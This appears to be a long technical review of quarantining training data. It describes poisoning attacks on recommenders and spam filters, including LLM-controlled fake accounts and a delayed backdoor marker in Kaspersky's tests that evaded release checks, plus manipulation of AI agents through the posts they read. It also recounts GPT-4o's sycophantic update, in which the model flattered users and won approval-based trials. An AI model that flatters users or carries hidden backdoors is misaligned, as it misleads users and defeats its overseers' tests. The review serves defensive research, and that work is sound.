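| Matrix factorisation | Pet supplies | 11.6% | 9.3% |
| Neural network | Books | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Neural network | Car products | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Neural network | Pet supplies | 15.8% | 18.9% |

Because the study's targets were random, a targeted book from the catalogue of 3,569 would normally appear in about 0.3% of top-ten lists. The attacks on books therefore increased exposure many times over. But older attack methods could already produce most of that increase, and the language model usually improved on them only modestly.

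However, the attack's accounts were harder to detect. Both detectors that Gu and colleagues tried performed worst on them. The recommenders' overall accuracy also changed little, so an operator monitoring only accuracy would probably have missed the attack.

Some of the harm came from the fake users' reviews of other products. In a test on a recommender that also uses review text, the target book appeared in 1.1% of top-ten lists under attack. This fell to 0.8% when the fake users' reviews of other books no longer mentioned the target's features. Quarantining only the ratings and reviews of a suspiciously popular item would leave part of the attack in the training set, which is a reason to quarantine data by account.

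#### Coordinated groups

In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave one language model control of a group of fake accounts. The model decided which accounts should act and when, and changed tactics if they seemed to have no effect on the recommender. In one test on film ratings, the attack raised the number of top-ten lists that included an unpopular film from about 2 to 40 per 1,000 users. The best earlier attack, with the same number of fake users, reached about 14. In a similar test on Amazon data, the number rose from 0.4 to 16 per 1,000.

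One detector caught about 90% of the fake accounts from earlier language-model attacks but only about 35% of these. However, the published accuracy, precision and recall imply that nearly half of the accounts in that test were fake and that the detector flagged about 58% of the genuine ones, so reversing its verdicts would have made it more accurate. The result is weak evidence about how a detector would perform after an operator had tuned it on real traffic, where fake accounts are usually much rarer.

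In this attack, the attacker learns from the recommendations that their own accounts receive. A quarantine could slow that learning as well as delay the effect of the poisoned data. If new data took two weeks to affect the recommender, ten rounds of trial and adjustment would take 20 weeks instead of a few days. However, the experiments did not include a quarantine, and an attacker could first practice on a copy of a similar recommender.

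#### What a detector can still use

The timing of reviews might reveal a coordinated group even when each profile looks normal. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) combines timing with the text of reviews and the network of users and products. It reports catching about 83% of language-model accounts while flagging 4.4% of genuine ones, with an F1 score of about 0.83. These figures are inconsistent, because fake users were at most 5% of the total, and at that share the F1 score would be only about 0.6. The false-alarm rates are also identical across four very different datasets. The idea is reasonable, but the study is not good evidence that it works.

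Profiles alone may not be enough for any detector to identify fake accounts. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* describes copying real users' profiles as a known limit on detection. If a fake account repeats a real customer's history and adds one rating, the copied history doesn't help identify it as fake. The operator needs other evidence, such as whether the account ever paid for anything or who else registered from the same place.

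Automation is no longer a reliable sign of fraud either. *The Like Trap* (2026) points out that X, formerly Twitter, provides tools for managing accounts with AI agents, and studies how attackers could manipulate such agents through the posts they read. A genuine account could then send misleading signals without its owner knowing. Trusting every verified owner would therefore miss the manipulated agents, though quarantining all automated activity would catch many honest users.

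### How votes become false labels

Spam filters and moderation models learn from users' judgments as well as their clicks. The SpamBayes attackers could only send emails, which the organisation then labelled correctly, but an attacker with accounts that receive the emails can also change the labels.

Suppose a spammer sends a message to 10,000 real users and 1,000 accounts of their own. Only 2% of the real users report it as spam, which gives 200 votes, while all 1,000 of the spammer's accounts mark it "not spam". The spammer controls 9% of the recipients but casts 83% of the votes, so a filter that follows the majority would learn that the message is legitimate. The imbalance can be worse for messages already in the spam folder, where few real users look.

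Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, reported in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to skew Gmail's filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but Bursztein did not say whether any succeeded. The account is good evidence that attackers target training data through user feedback, but it does not show how much damage they can do or which defence, if any, stopped them.

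Coordinated reporting makes legitimate content look abusive. If a moderation system removes a post after enough false reports and then trains on the removal, it learns from a false label. Once the model removes similar posts automatically, other users never see them and cannot object, so the evidence that would correct the error may never appear. This differs from a recommender, where the feedback loop produces misleading new evidence. To find such errors, an operator can send reviewers a random sample of what the model removes, including posts whose removal no one has appealed.

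There is clearer public evidence that people have the motive and opportunity for mass reporting than that it affects trained models. Bursztein describes a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in Apple's and Google's app stores to lower its ranking. The ratings could do harm as soon as the stores displayed or counted them, so keeping them out of a training set would not have been enough to prevent it.

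Attackers also sometimes add fake likes to innocent people's content, either to hide their own activity or to get those people punished. Bursztein therefore advises operators to check that feedback is authentic and combine it with other signals before penalising anyone. A quarantine requires the same caution, because an account that receives fake engagement may have done nothing wrong, and holding all of its data would give the attacker another way to harm it.

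### What Tay learned from users

Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot, on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later, after it posted racist and sexist messages. The public record does not establish how much Tay learned from users, although many people describe it as a model that users poisoned.

Many of the offensive posts came from users asking Tay to "repeat after me", which it did. It is unclear whether this command was built in or learned. Microsoft attributed the posts to a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but PCWorld reported that the company's Peter Lee did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld also reported that many people believed Tay learned the phrases it repeated. Some offensive replies did not involve the command, and could have come from what users had taught Tay, its original training data, or the conversation in progress.

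A quarantine would have helped only with what Tay learned from users. If Tay did update its parameters from conversations, a one-day hold would have kept the first day's messages out of training until Microsoft shut it down. The hold would not have stopped Tay from repeating a sentence on request. Preventing that requires checking the chatbot's output. Tay's case therefore supports testing chatbots against hostile users more than it supports quarantining their training data.

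### The GPT-4o update

Honest feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the company thinks this happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses and training makes those that score well on several reward signals more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.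 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, said that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the same honest ratings make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

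#### The tests and the rollback

OpenAI's standard tests on stored prompts generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. A model that had learned to win approval could therefore be expected to do well in the trial.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

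OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users were exposed to the faulty update for up to five days, even though OpenAI had a working older version ready.

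#### Whether a shift detector would have raised an alarm

A detector that monitored incoming ratings would probably not have raised an alarm before the release. OpenAI's explanation does not depend on a sudden change in how people rated answers. The company changed how it used the ratings, and a test for changes in the data does not detect changes in the training objective. Holding the ratings for longer would not have helped much either, because reviewers would have found real users' genuine opinions.

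A comparison of the old and new models' answers would have had a better chance. But almost every useful update changes a model's answers, so an alarm for any difference would go off constantly. The comparison would have needed to measure sycophancy, for example by counting how often each model agreed with a user who was plainly wrong. After the release, a detector might have flagged a change in ratings, but an operator could easily have taken higher ratings as good news.

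This case is a better argument for holding the model update until someone has resolved the testers' concerns than for holding the data. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional pre-release testing phase in which users could give direct feedback.

### Limiting, delaying and checking feedback

Limiting how much each account can contribute works well against a few very active accounts. Suppose 1,000 genuine users cast 10 votes each, and 20 fake accounts cast 500 each. The fake accounts are 2% of accounts but cast half the votes. Counting at most 20 votes per account cuts their share to about 4%. A gentler option is to give each further vote from an account less weight, as Bursztein suggests. If the second vote counts as a half, the third as a third and so on, the fake accounts' share is also about 4%,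 and very active genuine users still have some extra influence.

Like other per-source limits, neither rule helps against an attacker with enough accounts, such as 500 that cast 20 votes each. The fake users in Gu and colleagues' experiments behaved much like ordinary customers, so a limit loose enough for those customers would probably not have affected the fake users. Limits can also encourage attackers to acquire more accounts, and Bursztein blames rate limits for much of the black-market trade in accounts and internet addresses.

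Delaying votes from new accounts gives the operator time to find groups that registered or acted together. It is usually best to accept the vote at once but keep it out of the shared model's training data until the account passes some checks. Genuine users then do not notice the delay, and attackers learn less about which accounts the operator suspects. The delay offers less protection against hijacked accounts or old ones that an attacker has bought, because those already have a normal history.

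Developers can use a separate set of trusted judgments to check whether user feedback has made the model worse. Bursztein recommends keeping a "golden dataset" of attacks and normal content that every new classifier must label correctly before release, and running the new and old classifiers on the same traffic to see what has changed. Like the RONI test for spam filters, these checks would catch broad damage but could miss a campaign to get one spammer's messages through.

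Trusted raters bring their own biases, especially if they all come from one country or profession. These raters are most useful for checking whether a change is harmful, and less useful for deciding what everyone should like. Operators should keep the ratings for testing separate from those for training. The two sets were not fully separate in the GPT-4o trial.

### Who has to wait

Any rule that quarantines data from unusual behaviour will affect some genuine users more than others. Suppose a site has 9,400 users who speak the main language, 500 who speak a minority language and 100 fake accounts. Its detector learned mostly from main-language users, so it flags 2% of them but 20% of minority-language users. It also flags 80% of the fake accounts.

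| Group | Accounts | Held |
|---|---|---|
| Majority language | 9,400 | 188 |
| Minority language | 500 | 100 |
| Fake | 100 | 80 |

The detector flags only 2.9% of genuine users overall, but minority-language speakers are 5% of genuine users and 35% of the genuine users whose data the site quarantines. The recommender learns from 98% of genuine majority-language users and only 80% of genuine minority-language users. If its suggestions for the minority get worse as a result, those users may click less, which leaves even less data for the next retraining.

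New users face a similar problem, because they have little history to show that they are genuine. They may also be easier targets. Gu and colleagues found that the least active fifth of users were more likely than average to be recommended the attacker's item, and suggest that the recommender knew too little about their preferences. A long quarantine of such users' data could therefore make them more vulnerable to the manipulation it is meant to prevent.

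Real communities also act together. Members of a small group may all join a site in the same week, praise the same book or report the same abusive account. A coordination detector can flag this as a paid campaign, and discarding the group's reports would do the most harm when the abuse is real.

A system could reduce the burden by letting held data affect a user's own recommendations but not the shared model. The shopping recommender described earlier is already suited to this because it has a small network for each user alongside its main one. A new user would then get personal suggestions immediately, while a fake account would mostly affect its own recommendations. This does not work for spam or abuse reports, because their purpose is to protect other people.

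When a detector is not very accurate, an operator can also give suspicious data less weight instead of excluding it, as Yang, Gong and Cai propose for fake co-visits. In the example above, counting held data at half weight would let the recommender learn from the equivalent of 90% of the minority's data instead of 80%. But it would also let in half the influence of the fake accounts the detector caught, so down-weighting is better suited to film recommendations than to a spam filter.

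Operators should measure how often they hold data from each group, and for how long. They could set a separate threshold for each group to equalise false-alarm rates, but this would give attackers a reason to imitate the group with the most lenient threshold. It is safer to have people who know that group's language and habits review its held data sooner. Genuine data would then reach training faster, and no more unreviewed data would get in.

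## Measured costs of stale models

Quarantining genuine data leaves the model out of date, and operators have measured the resulting harm. Their figures are hard to compare because a model can be stale in several ways. Its newest training data may be old, the operator may update it rarely, or its training window may reach far into the past.

Suppose an operator retrains a model every Monday on eight weeks of data, and preparing the data takes two days. The newest data are two days old just after each update and nine days old just before the next. With daily updates, they would never be more than three days old. A one-week hold would add seven days to their age on any schedule. Shortening the window to two weeks would give the newest data more weight but would not make them any fresher. Studies of update frequency or window length are therefore only a rough guide to how much a hold would hurt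 performance.

### Advertising and recommendation

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) found that fresher data improved click predictions only slightly, much less than good input features did. Even a slight improvement could be valuable to Facebook, which had more than 750 million daily users.

In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) tested how often ByteDance's recommendation system should pass newly trained parameters to the model that serves users. They simulated the updates on a week of public advertising data from Criteo, training on the first five days and replaying the last two. Their metric was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random clicked ad above a random unclicked one.

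| Updates during the two days | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 79.4% |
| Every 5 hours | 79.66% |
| Every hour | 79.78% |
| Every 30 minutes | 79.80% |

Most of the benefit came from updating at all, and shortening the update interval from one hour to 30 minutes added almost nothing. More frequent updates also meant fresher data, so the test does not separate the effects of update frequency and data freshness.

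A live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models showed a much larger difference. Over seven days, AUC was 14% to 18% higher with continuous training than with batch training, which waits for data to accumulate. Liu and colleagues do not give the age of the batch model, so the AUC loss per day of staleness cannot be calculated from this result.

Yu and colleagues measured the loss within one hour. Without updates, a model's AUC was 1.29% lower on ByteDance's production data and 2.24% lower on Criteo's than with updates every ten minutes. The Criteo figure is several times the loss that Liu and colleagues found over two days. This may be because Yu and colleagues started from a first-day version of the model, so that the updates helped by adding more data as well as fresher data. They also cite industry studies in which AUC gains of 0.03% to 0.07% raised revenue by 0.4% to 2.4%.

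More recent production results separate the causes better. In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts clicks in real-time advertising auctions. Their metric, normalized entropy, compares the errors in a model's predicted probabilities with those of a forecast that gives every ad the average click rate. They froze the model's parameters, kept users' histories up to date, and let the gap between training and use grow to four days. The model's lead over the production system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. That lead was 0.81% in the main test, so a one-week hold would erase more than two-fifths of it if the decline stayed linear.

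The company now fine-tunes this model every day on the latest three days of data. Preparation, training and deployment take time, so the newest training data are one to two days old when the model uses them. Quarantining recent data would add to this delay.

*Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of stale parameters and stale inputs at the Russian search company Yandex. One Yandex model condenses each user's history into a stored summary that helps rank ads. Five-day-old summaries reduced the model's benefit to the ranker by 0.38 points, and a six-month-old model reduced it by 3.40 points. The full benefit of the deployed design on desktop search ads was 11.7 points.

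Ovchinnikov and colleagues concluded that regular retraining matters much more than refreshing the summaries, but they compared summaries that were five days old with a model that was six months old. Per day, the old summaries lowered performance by about 0.08 points and the old model by about 0.02, although neither loss is necessarily linear. Letting held data affect only a user's own recommendations, as suggested earlier, would therefore avoid part of the loss from a quarantine.

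In a ten-day live test on the home page of the Chinese shopping site Taobao, *AIGQ* (2026) found that daily updates consistently raised the click-through rate on suggested searches.

### The spring of 2020

The pandemic changed the data within days, and the most unusual recent data were often the most useful. The grocery delivery service Instacart uses workers' reports of whether they found each item to predict whether a store will have it. Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* reports that at the beginning of March 2020, workers found nearly 30% fewer of the items customers ordered, as customers stockpiled toilet paper, hand sanitiser and eggs.

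Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reported that the accuracy metric for Instacart's predictions of whether items were in stock fell from 93% to 61%. Instacart then trained on at most ten days of data instead of several weeks, recalculated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and adjusted the model's settings. By June the metric had risen to about 85%. Because Instacart made several changes while shopping habits were still shifting, the shorter window may explain only part of the recovery. Instacart later wrote that the model's design had also made it difficult to keep up with changes in stock.

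The sudden wave of "not found" reports would have looked to a detector much like a fault in the app or a campaign of false reports. A fixed 14-day hold would have kept out all ten days of data that Instacart came to rely on, and the model would have kept predicting full shelves. But a reviewer could have phoned a few stores and released most of the data the same day. The case is a good argument against a long automatic hold but a weak one against a quarantine with fast review.

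The food delivery company DoorDash predicts demand for each region and half hour so that enough drivers are available. *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19* (Cai, 2020) describes how the company's old model severely underestimated demand once restrictions began. In a three-week test after retraining, the new model's predictions were in the target range 95% of the time, compared with 67% for the old one. The gain came from new settings and input features as well as new data. DoorDash also found that a longer training window worked better.

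Training on a full year of data instead of eight weeks improved DoorDash's model significantly, although the company had expected old data to be misleading. Giving less weight to data from before the pandemic, or from its volatile first phase, made no difference or made the model worse. This is probably because the model's inputs include demand from recent days and weeks, so it could adjust to the new level of demand even though much of its training data was old. Consistent with this, the old model partly recovered without the redesign.

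A quarantine at DoorDash would have done the most harm if it had also cut off those inputs. Cai ran the tests months after the change, so they do not show how much harm a quarantine in March would have done. They do suggest that permanently discarding data from the unusual early weeks would not have helped.

### Language models

Language models also get worse on text written after their training data. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), Lazaridou and colleagues found in 2021 that using larger models did not solve the problem by itself, and Luu and colleagues found in 2022 that further training on newer text recovered only part of the lost performance.

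Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate small model on each year of three web collections, the longest of which covers 2013 to 2025. They then calculated

excess loss = loss of the model from year s on text from year t − loss of the model from year t on the same text.

Subtracting the second loss corrects for some years being harder to predict than others. The excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the years. It was larger when a model trained on earlier years was tested on later ones than the other way round.

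Some of this drift came from how the data were collected. The composition of all three collections changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, their source archive, began visiting a wider range of sites. A shift detector could have raised an alarm then, and a reviewer could have found the harmless cause in the archive's announcements.

#### Which subjects age

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, updated language models month by month on 114 Common Crawl releases from May 2013 to July 2024. They measured each version's perplexity on past, current and future text. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better. For a three-billion-parameter model updated without replaying old data, the table shows how much higher perplexity was on future months than on the current month. The percentages are approximate because they are calculated from differences between the published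 averages.

| Text | Extra perplexity on future text |
|---|---|
| Documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library | 19% |
| General web pages | 17% |
| News pages | 11% |
| Programming answers on Stack Overflow | 10% |
| Wikipedia pages | 4% |
| Documentation for NumPy, an older numerical library | About 0% |
| Mathematics answers | −2% |

The gaps between training and testing ranged from a month to many years, so a hold of a few weeks would do far less harm. But the ranking is useful for setting hold times. Developers could hold new mathematics answers for months without noticeable harm, while documentation for a changing library needs faster review. PyTorch came out in 2016, so the earliest versions of the model had never seen it.

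Replaying old data similarly helped on mathematics and NumPy but hurt on Stack Overflow and PyTorch. On general web text, a model that spent half of each month's training on replayed data nearly matched or beat a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years, and used 62% less computation. Frequent updates can therefore save money even where having recent data matters little.

#### Questions about recent events

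Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, generated more than 31,000 forecasting questions from daily news. Between January 2020 and December 2024, model accuracy fell by an average of 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice ones. Part of this drop reflects a change in the task, from recalling events that may be in the training data, such as those of 2020, to forecasting events that happened after training ended.

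The measured decline also depends on how the questions are written. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on questions about scientific papers published over 26 months. Performance did not fall after the training cutoff on questions written by a language model, but it did fall on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the same papers. Rephrasing the tasks in a well-known coding benchmark removed a decline that earlier researchers had reported. A score that stays flat after the cutoff is therefore weak evidence that a model is up to date.

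Researchers can also use a model's answers to estimate how recent its training data are. *LLMLagBench* (2025) does this by looking for change-points in accuracy on 1,713 questions about news events.

#### How far retrieval helps

A model can use new information without training on it if a search system supplies current documents with each question. In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 66.67% of questions about 2024 news without documents. Accuracy was often above 80% when models could search a collection of articles, and in most cases above 93% when GPT-4o-mini received the full article. Most of the remaining difficulty was in finding the right passage.

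Retrieval worked less well for forecasting. In Dai and colleagues' tests, retrieving recent articles could improve accuracy, but performance still declined over time. Someone forecasting an election needs background knowledge that a few retrieved articles may not contain.

Retrieved documents can also be wrong. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on questions with changing answers. Accuracy was 70.8% with only correct, current documents and 64.6% with outdated ones added. It fell to 55.6% with a natural mixture of distracting documents, and to 43.1% and 34.0% in two tests with deliberately misleading ones. An operator who sends quarantined documents to the search system would therefore still expose users to any poisoned content in them. This mistake is easier to undo than training on the documents, because deleting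 a document from a search index removes its influence at once.

### How quickly performance falls

The next table orders domains roughly by how soon researchers or operators saw a clear loss. It includes the malware result from the earlier replays for comparison.

| Domain | Source | Time until a clear loss | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations at ByteDance | Yu and colleagues | Within an hour | AUC 1.29% lower |
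| Ad clicks, simulated updates | Liu and colleagues | Within 5 hours | AUC 0.14 points lower than with 30-minute updates |
| Real-time ad auctions | Ploshkin and colleagues | About 2 days | 0.1 points of the model's lead |
| Grocery availability in March 2020 | Vanian | Days or weeks | Accuracy metric down from 93% to 61% |
| Search ads at Yandex | Ovchinnikov and colleagues | At most 6 months | 3.40 points of the model's benefit |
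| Android malware | Chen and colleagues | At most 6 months | F1 score down from 0.99 to 0.76 |
| General web text | Li and colleagues | Months to years | Perplexity 17% higher |
| News forecasting | Dai and colleagues | Years | Accuracy on true-or-false questions down 21.55% |

The losses are in different units, so only the times can be compared, and those depend partly on which delays people chose to test. Yandex's model had surely lost some of its benefit before six months. For the two-day entry on advertising auctions, the table uses the smallest difference that was statistically significant in Ploshkin and colleagues' main test, though an advertiser might care about a smaller one.

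Even so, like the headline experiment, the range suggests that no single hold time suits every subject. A one-day hold would probably do substantial harm to a short-video recommender's performance but barely affect a model that answers mathematics questions. An abrupt change can also suddenly move a domain up the table, as happened with groceries.

### What an average leaves out

A small drop in average performance can hide a large drop on new kinds of data. Suppose a model catches 90% of fraud, and a new scam then makes up 2% of fraud cases. If the stale model catches only 10% of the new scam, its overall detection rate falls from 90% to 88.4%. An operator might accept that, but the new scam succeeds nine times out of ten, so scammers have a strong incentive to use it more. If it grew to 30% of fraud cases before the model could learn from it, overall detection would fall to 66%.

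New words pose the same problem for language models. *YourBench* (2025) reports that Deng and colleagues found accuracy drops of 20% or more on concepts that appeared long after a model's training cutoff. Such concepts make up little of the text in a general test, so these drops would barely lower the average score.

Staleness can also harm some tasks in a system much more than others. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) measured the effect of serving stored recommendations instead of fresh ones. Ranking quality changed by at most 4% on one task, but on another it fell by 31% after 24 hours and 41% after 48. The delay was in serving rather than training, but an operator who looked only at the first task would also misjudge the harm from holding back training data.

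New products and new users are hard to predict because the model has little history for them. A shop that introduces a phone may care more about recommending it well in its first week than about a slight improvement across the whole catalogue, so it should report the loss on items and users that first appeared during the hold separately from the overall average.

### Delaying some data instead of all

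Nearly all of these studies delayed every new example, whereas a quarantine triggered by an alarm delays only some. If it holds back 5% of the stream, the model can still learn most ordinary changes on time from the rest, so the average loss should usually be smaller than the published figures.

ByteDance's backup policy gives a rough idea of the effect of delaying only some updates. Its system saves a copy of the training parameters once a day, so a failed server loses up to a day of updates. Liu and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 servers and a daily failure rate of 0.01%, one would fail about every ten days. With 15 million daily users, each failure would lose a day's feedback from 15,000 of them. ByteDance saw almost no loss of quality after it switched to daily copies. But those users are only 0.1% of the total, so average quality would barely change even if their recommendations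 became much worse.

The users affected by a server failure are also close to a random sample. A quarantine selects data because they are unusual, so it can delay nearly all the data about a new product and almost nothing else. For that product, the model may be as stale as if the operator had held all the data. The published losses are therefore more relevant to the held group than to the whole system.

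An operator may also miss the cost if the test set excludes the held data. Thomas and colleagues found, across 19 open models and 12 dated datasets, that older test results were worse at predicting later performance. Testing the current model on held data would expose the problem without training on them, although poisoned examples could distort the score. A safer way to estimate the cost is to replay a past product launch on data that people have since checked, once with the hold and once without. The operator can then compare the two models only on the new product.

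## How operators hold data and updates in practice

The best-documented systems for holding items back delay emails, encyclopedia edits or finished model updates rather than training examples. Each shows how part of a quarantine works at full scale, with users who notice the delay.

### Kaspersky's email quarantine

The security company Kaspersky makes suspicious email wait while its spam filters catch up. Benkovich, Dedenok and Golubev (2020), in *DeepQuarantine for Suspicious Mail*, explain that most of the spam their filters miss becomes detectable soon after the next filter update. An ordinary filter has already delivered it by then, because it judges each email only once. DeepQuarantine adds a second judgement:

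1. An email passes through the usual spam filters.
2. If they don't block it, the customer's system sends some of its headers, the technical lines that accompany a message, to a neural network in Kaspersky's cloud.
3. If the network classifies the email as suspicious, it goes into a quarantine folder on the customer's own machine.
4. Kaspersky's experts and automated services meanwhile write new detection rules, often from other emails that arrive during the hold.
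5. When the time is up, the updated filters scan the email again and either block or deliver it.

The network uses the email's message identifier, the order of its headers and the name of the mail program, and never the text of the email. Spammers often write their own mail programs, which leave traces in all three of these inputs.

According to Kaspersky's support note *KSMG/KLMS messages delayed for 50 minutes*, the company's mail gateway holds suspicious messages for 50 minutes by default. Administrators can change the hold time, release messages by hand or turn the feature off. The gateway delivers an email immediately if the cloud service takes too long to answer, and it delivers a held email unless a second scan finds something wrong.

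Benkovich and colleagues trained the network on 120 million emails and tested it on 40 million later ones. At the threshold they chose, 99.8% of the emails it flagged were spam, and it flagged 82.3% of all spam. In four weeks of live use, it detected up to 30% of the spam that the filters had missed.

The 99.8% probably overstates how often a held email is spam. About 40% of the test emails were spam, which implies that the network wrongly flagged about 0.11% of legitimate mail. In use, the network receives only the mail that the filters let through. If 1% of that mail were spam and the network still flagged 82.3% of it, about 12% of the held emails would be legitimate. The share would be higher if spam that evades the filters is harder for the network to recognise.

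Such a short hold works because spammers send many similar messages, so a rule written for one copy can block the others. In the earlier hold-time model, this is a case where people and software discover bad items quickly. Poisoned training data may have no near-copies and show no sign of harm within an hour, so the 50-minute hold is not a guide to how long an operator should hold training data.

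DeepQuarantine also holds email messages rather than training examples. Its network is trained on email headers that customers have agreed to share, labelled with the spam filter's verdicts. The quarantine does nothing to keep poisoned examples out of that training data.

#### Poisoning the quarantine's own model

Kaspersky tested what an attacker could do with this opening. *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published on the company's research site, Securelist, describes a hypothetical attacker who wants a rival company's emails quarantined. The attacker sends spam that resembles the rival's mail in its technical details. The filters correctly label it as spam, and the network wrongly learns to treat those details as signs of spam. The attacker's aim is the same as in the SpamBayes example of the contractor and the competing bid.

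The researchers added such examples to both the training data and the test data. In the simplest version of the attack, the network began to quarantine the rival's mail once poison exceeded about 5% of the training data. With 100 million training emails, an attacker would have to send more than five million, which the company's monitoring would probably detect. A version with a hidden marker needed only 0.1%, or 100,000 emails. Neither version noticeably changed the network's precision or recall, so the poisoned model would have passed a release test based on those two measures.

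Kaspersky then looked for a better release test. Standard statistical tests were unsuitable because on large samples they found significant differences even between two models trained on clean data, and on small samples they often missed the attack because few of the targeted emails were included. The researchers instead compared the scores that the old and new models gave to legitimate emails, using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of scores would have to move to match the other. To learn how much difference was normal, they compared models trained on clean data from different periods.

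This test detected the attacks described so far. It is a good pattern for other operators because its threshold is based on ordinary change over time rather than a standard significance level. However, it needs a clean history, and a genuine change larger than any in that history could still cause a false alarm.

The test failed against a third version, whose marker would become active only a year later. The poisoned model behaved normally in every check before release. A trial with a small group of customers would not have caught the problem either, since nothing would go wrong until the marker was active. Securelist recommends auditing the data for possible markers, and holding the data would help only if it gave someone time to do that audit.

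The company also recommends limiting each source's share of the training data, though it notes that attackers can evade such limits by sending data from many hijacked computers.

### Automatic checks before retraining

Large companies check incoming data for faults far more often than for attacks. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues that Google should treat data as a production asset in its own right, because input errors can cancel out any gains in the speed or accuracy of training. Google's method compares each example with a schema, which describes the types and values each field should contain. It can also measure how far a field's distribution has shifted.

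Schema checks catch a negative age or a word where a number should be, but they are much less useful when the wrong values are plausible, as when a field switches from miles to kilometres. In *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, who built a validation system at Meta, call schema checks necessary but not sufficient. They also report that alarms based on distances between distributions went off too often in their own work and in Google's.

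Part of the reason is the number of features, the inputs a model uses. Meta's datasets can have tens of thousands. Suppose a dataset has 20,000 features, each follows a bell curve, and a daily check raises an alarm for every feature more than three standard deviations from its average. The check would typically raise about 54 alarms on a day when nothing was wrong.

#### How engineers came to ignore the alarms

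Meta's earlier system alerted the engineer on duty when the share of filled-in values for a feature fell by more than 30%. Engineers silenced the alerts because so many were false alarms. Some got better results by adjusting the thresholds by hand, but this took too much work to keep up, and they eventually abandoned the method. Shankar and colleagues also cite a 2021 case study by Lwakatare and colleagues, which found that most engineering teams ignored such alerts, much as Axelsson had expected for intrusion alarms.

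GATE, Meta's replacement, reduces each day's data to a short summary. It calculates six statistics for every feature, such as the average and the share of missing values, and expresses each as a number of standard deviations from the previous week's values. It then groups features that tend to move together and averages within each group, so that one fault affecting 50 related features counts once instead of 50 times. It compares the day with the most similar earlier days and raises an alarm if even those are very different. It uses single days because a Saturday may look strange next to a weekly average but normal next to another Saturday.

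#### How many alarms were useful

Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on about a month of data from each of two Instagram models. They counted a day as a failure if the model's error rose, its predicted probabilities became unreliable, or clicks fell by more than a set amount. Depending on how strict the definition was, 17% to 33% of days were failures for the first model and 44% to 59% for the second, so an alarm that went off every day would have been right that often.

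The researchers set each detector to catch 90% of failures and measured the share of its alarms that were genuine. For the first model, the best method's share was on average 2.9 times that of an earlier detector. No share can exceed 100%, so for at least one definition of failure, at most about 34% of the earlier detector's alarms were genuine. For the second model, where failures were common, the ratio was only 1.3. A month with a 17% failure rate contains about five failures, so these ratios could easily change with more data.

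For a quarantine, the definition of failure matters more than the sample size. An engineer confirmed that the failures were real performance problems, but these could include a drop in clicks after a major news event as well as a software fault. An alarm could therefore count as "genuine" in this test even if the data were correct and the world had changed. The test shows that GATE is better at finding days that cause trouble, but not that it is better at telling bad data from real change.

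GATE also helped engineers diagnose problems. In one case, a model with more than 10,000 features had performed badly for several days, and nobody had found the cause. Most features had at least one unusual statistic, but the most unusual group that GATE identified consisted largely of audio features, which pointed to a fault in the app's sound. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that knowing where to look helps a reviewer with a small budget as much as a better alarm does.

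#### What happens after an alarm

At Meta, an alarm alerts the engineer on duty but does not automatically stop training. The engineer can keep the newly trained model out of production while the old one continues to serve users. Shankar and colleagues describe the same tradeoff as in a quarantine, between a stale model and a broken one.

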